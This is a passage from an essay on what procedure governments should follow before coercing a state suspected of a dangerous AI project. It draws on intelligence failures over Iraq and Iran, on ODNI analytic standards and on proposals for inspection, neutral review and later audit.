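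### What an inspection gives away

An accused state can fairly object that inspectors would learn its secrets. Someone who reads the code for a training run may learn how to copy the run, and a data centre may also be used for military work.

The draft agreement does too little about this. It requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant, but it also forbids the technical body to withhold anything from the United States and China. That is the opposite of Blix's "one-way traffic" rule. If inspectors examined a company in a third country, the governments of its two strongest competitors could read the inspectors' files.

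Engineers have proposed several ways to check a model without revealing it. A sealed environment on the chip could run only code that both sides had approved and give inspectors a test result without showing them the model. An AI system could review a laboratory's code and report only whether it broke a rule. The draft also forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from a training site, and allows more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites.

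Much of this technology is not ready to protect secrets from a determined state. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They suggest compensating until then by giving inspectors more physical access. That may be enough for a government mainly worried about being cheated, but the accused state is objecting to that kind of access.

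Better devices would also not hide a data centre's location. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of gathering chips at declared sites is that other members could disable them more easily. A government that has heard its rivals threaten sabotage under MAIM might see an inspection as a way to identify targets, however well the inspectors protected its code.

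## What procedure should come before coercion?

Analysts in the accusing government judge the strength of the case against a suspected AI project long before an inspector reaches a data centre. In December 2004, the US Congress tried to make such analysts more reliable by passing the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the US intelligence agencies. The act also required the director's office (ODNI) to put someone in charge of ensuring that finished intelligence is objective, draws on all available sources and is "independent of political considerations", according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

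### The rules analysts now follow

ODNI issued detailed standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015. The table compares some of the errors over Iraq with the rules in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, and in ICD 206, a companion directive on sources.

| What went wrong over Iraq | What the rules now ask of analysts |
|---|---|
| They called Curveball "credible" when nobody had checked who he was | Describe a source's access, motives and possible bias, and whether anyone has validated him |
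| Three reports on Niger came from the same forgeries | Cite the most original source available |
| They asked only whether the tubes could work in centrifuges | Assess plausible alternative explanations |
| They built one uncertain judgement on another | Separate information from assumptions, and explain what follows if a key assumption is wrong |
| They moved from "could have" biological weapons to "has" | Explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones |
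| Nuclear analysts could hardly imagine changing their minds | Name the signs that would change the judgement |

Words of probability now have fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means 55–80%. Analysts may not use these words in the same sentence as a confidence level, and they must tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the text of ICD 206, encourages analysts to add a short statement on their sources as a whole, including which matter most and which really corroborate one another. A senator who read such a statement in 2002 would have learned that the case for mobile weapons plants depended on one man.

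The rule has gaps, however. The statement is "strongly encouraged" but not required. In a crisis, analysts can send out a paper without full sourcing and supply the rest up to 30 days later, and a president may have gone to war by then. Officials also remove the sourcing from any version meant for the public, so its readers would know no more about the sources than readers of the 2002 white paper did.

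It is hard to tell how much the standards have helped. ODNI regularly reviews intelligence papers against them and reports the findings to Congress, but in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder (2019) asked whether the grading scale is reliable or valid. Even a high grade would mainly show that the analysts had followed the standards, which they can do and still reach the wrong conclusion.

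Later cases are somewhat encouraging. The agencies had high confidence that Syria had built a reactor but low confidence that it had a weapons program, and they kept the two judgments separate. In 2026 they stood by a cautious view of Iran that the president did not want to hear. But they had also been cautious about Iraq until 2001, so these examples are weak evidence that the reforms caused their later caution.

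An analyst under political pressure can complain in confidence to an ombuds at ODNI. The ombuds is supposed to act independently but reports to one of the director's deputies, which is awkward if the pressure comes from the director's own staff, as it did when Joe Kent was Gabbard's chief of staff. The standards also apply only to what analysts write, so a president can still tell the public something else.

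### Making leaders answer for their claims

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a scheme to restrain leaders as well. A state wanting to use preventive force would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to let an impartial body examine the case afterwards. The reviewers would compare what the state had claimed with what it found, and ask whether its use of force had been proportionate.

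A state that attacked without justification would face penalties, such as paying compensation. To make sure it paid, it could be required to deposit the money beforehand, as the United States and Iran did in the 1981 settlement that ended their hostage crisis. If it was occupying the other country, it would lose much of its say over the occupation but would still have to protect and feed the population.

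States that had opposed the attack could also face penalties for blocking action if the danger turned out to be real. The scheme therefore includes penalties for both false positives and false negatives.

The United States could veto a Security Council finding against itself. Buchanan and Keohane suggested that the Council decide in advance to treat votes on the review and its penalties as procedural, because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. Under their proposal, a state that could not get the Council's approval for an attack could take its case to a coalition of democracies, with similar reviews before and after.

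*Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta 2018) describes critics who think that only something close to a world government could enforce the rules on a powerful state. Buchanan replied that states planning to use force want allies and credibility, which gives them a reason to accept some limits. The Gulf War gives him some support, since the Security Council approved it and other countries paid about 80% of its cost. In the first months of the 2003 war, the United States was paying more than 80% of the cost, but the prospect of paying most of the bill had not stopped it from invading. The scheme would probably have more influence on an ally such as Britain, whose government needed to persuade its own parliament.

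Penalties might also discourage attacks that were justified on the evidence. In the earlier example, a strike that did 100 units of harm and could prevent 500 had a threshold of 20%. If the attacker has to pay a fine of 100 whenever it is wrong, it will not strike until the probability reaches 33%, so it will hold back between 20% and 33%, where a strike would be justified.

That calculation assumes that the attacker already cares about all the harm it does. If it counts only the 40 units of harm to its own side, then without a fine it would strike once the probability reached 8%, which is much too low a threshold. The fine raises the threshold to about 23%, close to the right one. A fine can therefore correct for a government's indifference to foreigners, though in practice nobody could set it so precisely.

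It would be fairer to penalise governments for misrepresenting their evidence than for being wrong. A government that put the chance of a threat at 30%, showed why, and then found nothing may have acted reasonably. Buchanan and Keohane's proposal allows for this, because its reviewers would consider whether the justification had been reasonable. Under such a rule, George W. Bush's officials could have defended their belief that Iraq had chemical weapons, but Dick Cheney would have had trouble defending his claim that there was "no doubt" about it.

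The legal philosopher Matthew Lister doubted that the scheme would produce better judgements. In *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?* (2011), he expected a state considering war to hold back some of what it knew, and pointed out that groups do not necessarily reason better than individuals. The allied services that all believed Iraq had weapons are an example. *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), a reply to Buchanan and Keohane, argues that they never showed why a state becomes a legitimate target before it has attacked anyone, a problem that better evidence cannot solve.

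Banta tested the scheme on an imaginary Iraq War in which the weapons were real and the United States had agreed to a later review. He thought the occupation would probably still have gone badly. By a common rule of thumb, stabilising Iraq would have taken about 500,000 troops, and the United States never had 200,000 there. Asking for 500,000 beforehand would have made the war look like a conquest. A review limited to the evidence of danger could therefore approve an attack that does more harm than good.

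### Showing secrets to a neutral body

*Secrets in Global Governance*, by Allison Carnegie and Carson, partly answers Lister's worry about states holding back information. It studies the "disclosure dilemma". A government that knows another state is breaking the rules would like to prove it, but the target may learn from the published proof how to hide. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs. Serbian leaders realised what others could see, and had the mass graves dug up and the evidence scattered.

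The two political scientists argue that an international body can help if governments trust it to keep secrets. The body receives the intelligence in confidence, has its own experts check it, and publishes only its conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia worked partly this way. It promised to protect confidential material, heard more witnesses in private, and used intelligence to find other evidence. The United States then gave it information that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader.

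Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The fall is harder to attribute to better protection of intelligence, because the IAEA also began paying much more attention to hidden sites after 1991.

The protection does not have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few countries to break into his organisation's computers, but they still shared information because most others could not. The body also needs a reputation for neutrality and experts who can reject bad information. When someone leaked a graph from intelligence given to the IAEA, the Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that the agency's credibility would suffer badly if it did not vet such material rigorously.

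The Niger papers illustrate the value of sharing evidence early. If Washington had given them to the IAEA as soon as its embassy in Rome received them, Bush might have known they were forgeries well before he used the uranium claim in January.

An accused state may also have secrets that would clear it. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry, and Canada withheld much of the information that could have helped its defence. A company accused of training a forbidden AI model could be in the same position if its best evidence was its own code. The World Trade Organization has since learned to handle confidential business information, and an AI inspectorate would need to do the same.

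Governments would still choose which intelligence to share, so inspectors could end up investigating a country's rivals and never hear about its allies. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, still considers such sharing essential. Intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of a hidden program, while inspectors can visit the site and their reports have more legitimacy.

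### A checklist, tested on Iraq and Iran

These proposals suggest six things a government should do before it threatens or uses serious coercion. The verdicts in the table are about the decision to attack, which is harder to change than an intelligence estimate.

| Safeguard | Would it have changed the decision on Iraq in 2003? | On Iran in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| **Published dissents.** Name the agencies that disagree; a leader who overrules them explains why | Probably not. The Senate vote might have been closer, but the resolution passed by 54 votes | Probably not. The agencies' public view already conflicted with Trump's |
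| **Independent sources.** Count the original sources for each main claim, and disclose who has questioned them | Not alone. It would have exposed the dependence on Curveball, but not the error over the tubes | Probably not, though it would have made the two-week claim harder to defend |
| **Adversarial review.** Let specialists outside the responsible agency see everything and argue the opposite case | Possibly. It could have removed most of the nuclear case | Probably not. The agencies already rejected the claim of an imminent bomb |
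| **Right to answer.** Put the specific accusation to the accused, and have a neutral body check the reply | Probably not alone. Iraq's true answer about the tubes did not persuade Washington | Possibly a delay. Technical talks were only days away |
| **Time-limited inspection.** Agree on the sites, the questions and an end date | The best chance, if Bush had been willing to accept the result | The best chance, if Iran had opened the sites and Trump had waited |
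| **Later audit.** Agree beforehand that outsiders will compare the claims with the facts | Probably not. Officials expected to find weapons | Probably not, though Trump might have spoken more carefully |

The adversarial review would have required few extra resources in 2002, because the government already employed the necessary centrifuge experts. Reviewers with the power to demand evidence could have made the CIA get the specifications of the Italian rocket. Without the tubes as evidence, Bush would have had little support for his warnings about a nuclear weapon, though he could still have cited the agencies' mistaken confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

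Reviewers should also argue the case for danger when an agency is reassuring. In 1990 someone should have pressed the agencies on what Iraq might be hiding, and in 2007 someone could have asked whether the failure to find a plutonium plant was a good reason to doubt that Syria wanted a weapon. A review of Iran would have had to consider that it might have a small enrichment plant nobody had found. That possibility would have strengthened the case for inspection, but not the claim that a bomb was two weeks away.

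An inspection is useful only if a government can still change its decision after seeing the results. Congress authorised the Iraq war in October 2002, before the inspectors had returned to Iraq. If it had required a second vote after they reported in March 2003, members would have voted knowing that the IAEA had found no nuclear program and that the Niger papers were not authentic. Bush might have won that vote as well, since Hans Blix could not rule out chemical and biological weapons. But Bush would have had to explain why those suspected weapons made it necessary to invade without waiting a few more months.

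In Iran's case, the United States could have demanded access to Isfahan and other important sites by a fixed date. Iran had reportedly just offered broad inspections. If Iran had let the IAEA in, the inspectors might have found the uranium. A refusal would have strengthened the case for pressure without proving that Iran was building a bomb.

The audit would deter bluffing better than it would deter honest mistakes, because an official who is sure that the weapons exist expects the auditors to vindicate him. An audit is still worth having for the next dispute, provided that it covers politicians as well as analysts, which the Robb–Silberman commission's inquiry did not.

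None of the six steps would have done much to stop a president who was determined to attack and free to ignore them, as Bush and Trump both seem to have been. Someone else has to withhold something the leader needs until the checklist is complete. A legislature could refuse to authorise or fund an attack until then, and allies could refuse to lend their bases. That would not stop a president who was prepared to act alone, but it would make acting alone harder.

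A milder measure needs less procedure beforehand. A government could put a company on a trade blacklist and hear the company's answer afterwards, as long as someone outside the accusing department can order the company's removal from the list.

### If there is no time

These steps take time, and a fast-moving AI project might not leave enough. If the runaway progress that Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors fear took only a few weeks, a rival that waited for a review and an inspection might be too late to act. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledged a similar problem. Britain and France had better grounds for fearing Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by then Germany was harder to stop.

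Much of the delay in an inspection comes from setting it up, which states can do before anyone is accused. The IAEA's inspectors took about three months to reach their main conclusion on Iraq, but they were returning after four years away and had to catch up on what Iraq had built since. Inspectors who already worked at a large AI data centre and knew its staff and records could investigate an accusation much faster. METR's staff at Anthropic have this advantage, though no government has assigned them to check on a foreign rival.

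States could also agree in advance on what would trigger action. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane proposed such agreements for coups and humanitarian crises. An elected government would sign a contract naming the states that could intervene if someone overthrew it by force. They excluded "creeping authoritarianism" as a trigger because people would disagree about whether it was happening. They also admitted that states might break their promise to help.

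An "aggressive bid for dominance" in AI would be as vague a trigger as creeping authoritarianism. Disconnecting the monitoring equipment or barring inspectors from a declared site would be much clearer. Equipment failure can still set off a clear trigger by accident, so the response should be an urgent inspection, not an attack. These triggers would also miss a project at an undeclared site.

While the inspectors worked, the suspected developer could pause the training run and usually resume it later from a saved copy of the model. A pause would still leave expensive chips idle and might let a competitor catch up, so it should end automatically unless the accuser produced specific evidence within a short period. In return for the pause, the accuser would promise not to sabotage the project. Other governments could suspend chip sales in the meantime, but that would do little to slow a developer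 that already had its chips.

A pause needs the developer's consent or inspectors who can enforce it, so it works best among states that have already made an agreement. Against a secret project in a hostile country, the only options might be to act on poor evidence or do nothing. A government might then be right to act, but its own experts can test the claim that there is no time. American experts could have told Trump within hours that their estimate for Iran was several months, not two weeks. If a danger is developing so fast that a few hours is too long to wait, foreign intelligence is unlikely to have noticed it in time.

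### After a shocking event

Procedures are most likely to fail when people are frightened. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sees a warning in how the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the Iraq war. He argues that before the attacks, several groups in the Bush administration were competing over foreign policy and none dominated. One group had wanted to remove Saddam for years. Iraq had not carried out the attacks, but they seemed to confirm this group's general view that the United States should use its power against hostile states, so it gained influence.

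Shlegeris thinks an AI disaster could have a similar effect, even if it came nowhere near threatening human survival. If criminals used an AI system to kill thousands of people, for example, officials who mainly feared an AI takeover might gain power. They might then push through drastic measures that had little to do with the crime, and carry them out badly. In his account, a fairly small group of officials drove the response to 11 September, and the public began to call for a war with Iraq only after the administration had argued for one.

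He offers this as a possibility, not a forecast, and says he is not an expert on the Iraq war. He also points out that covid killed huge numbers of people without producing a comparable reaction. A disaster might instead strengthen other groups, such as people who want their own country to build superintelligence first. And a group that has long warned of a danger may be right. Officials who worried about al-Qaeda before 2001 deserved more attention than they got.

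A shock can reasonably change how much harm people think is possible. After 11 September it made sense to take mass-casualty terrorism more seriously. But the attacks revealed almost nothing about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, so they should hardly have changed estimates of how likely that was. After an AI disaster, a government that wants to sabotage a foreign laboratory should have to present evidence about that laboratory, not just about the disaster.

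Officials would find it hard to invent such rules during a crisis, when asking for more evidence can look like weakness. Supporters of drastic action may have had a plan ready for years, as advocates of removing Saddam did. Governments would therefore need to choose the reviewers, agree on the triggers and place the inspectors before any country is accused.
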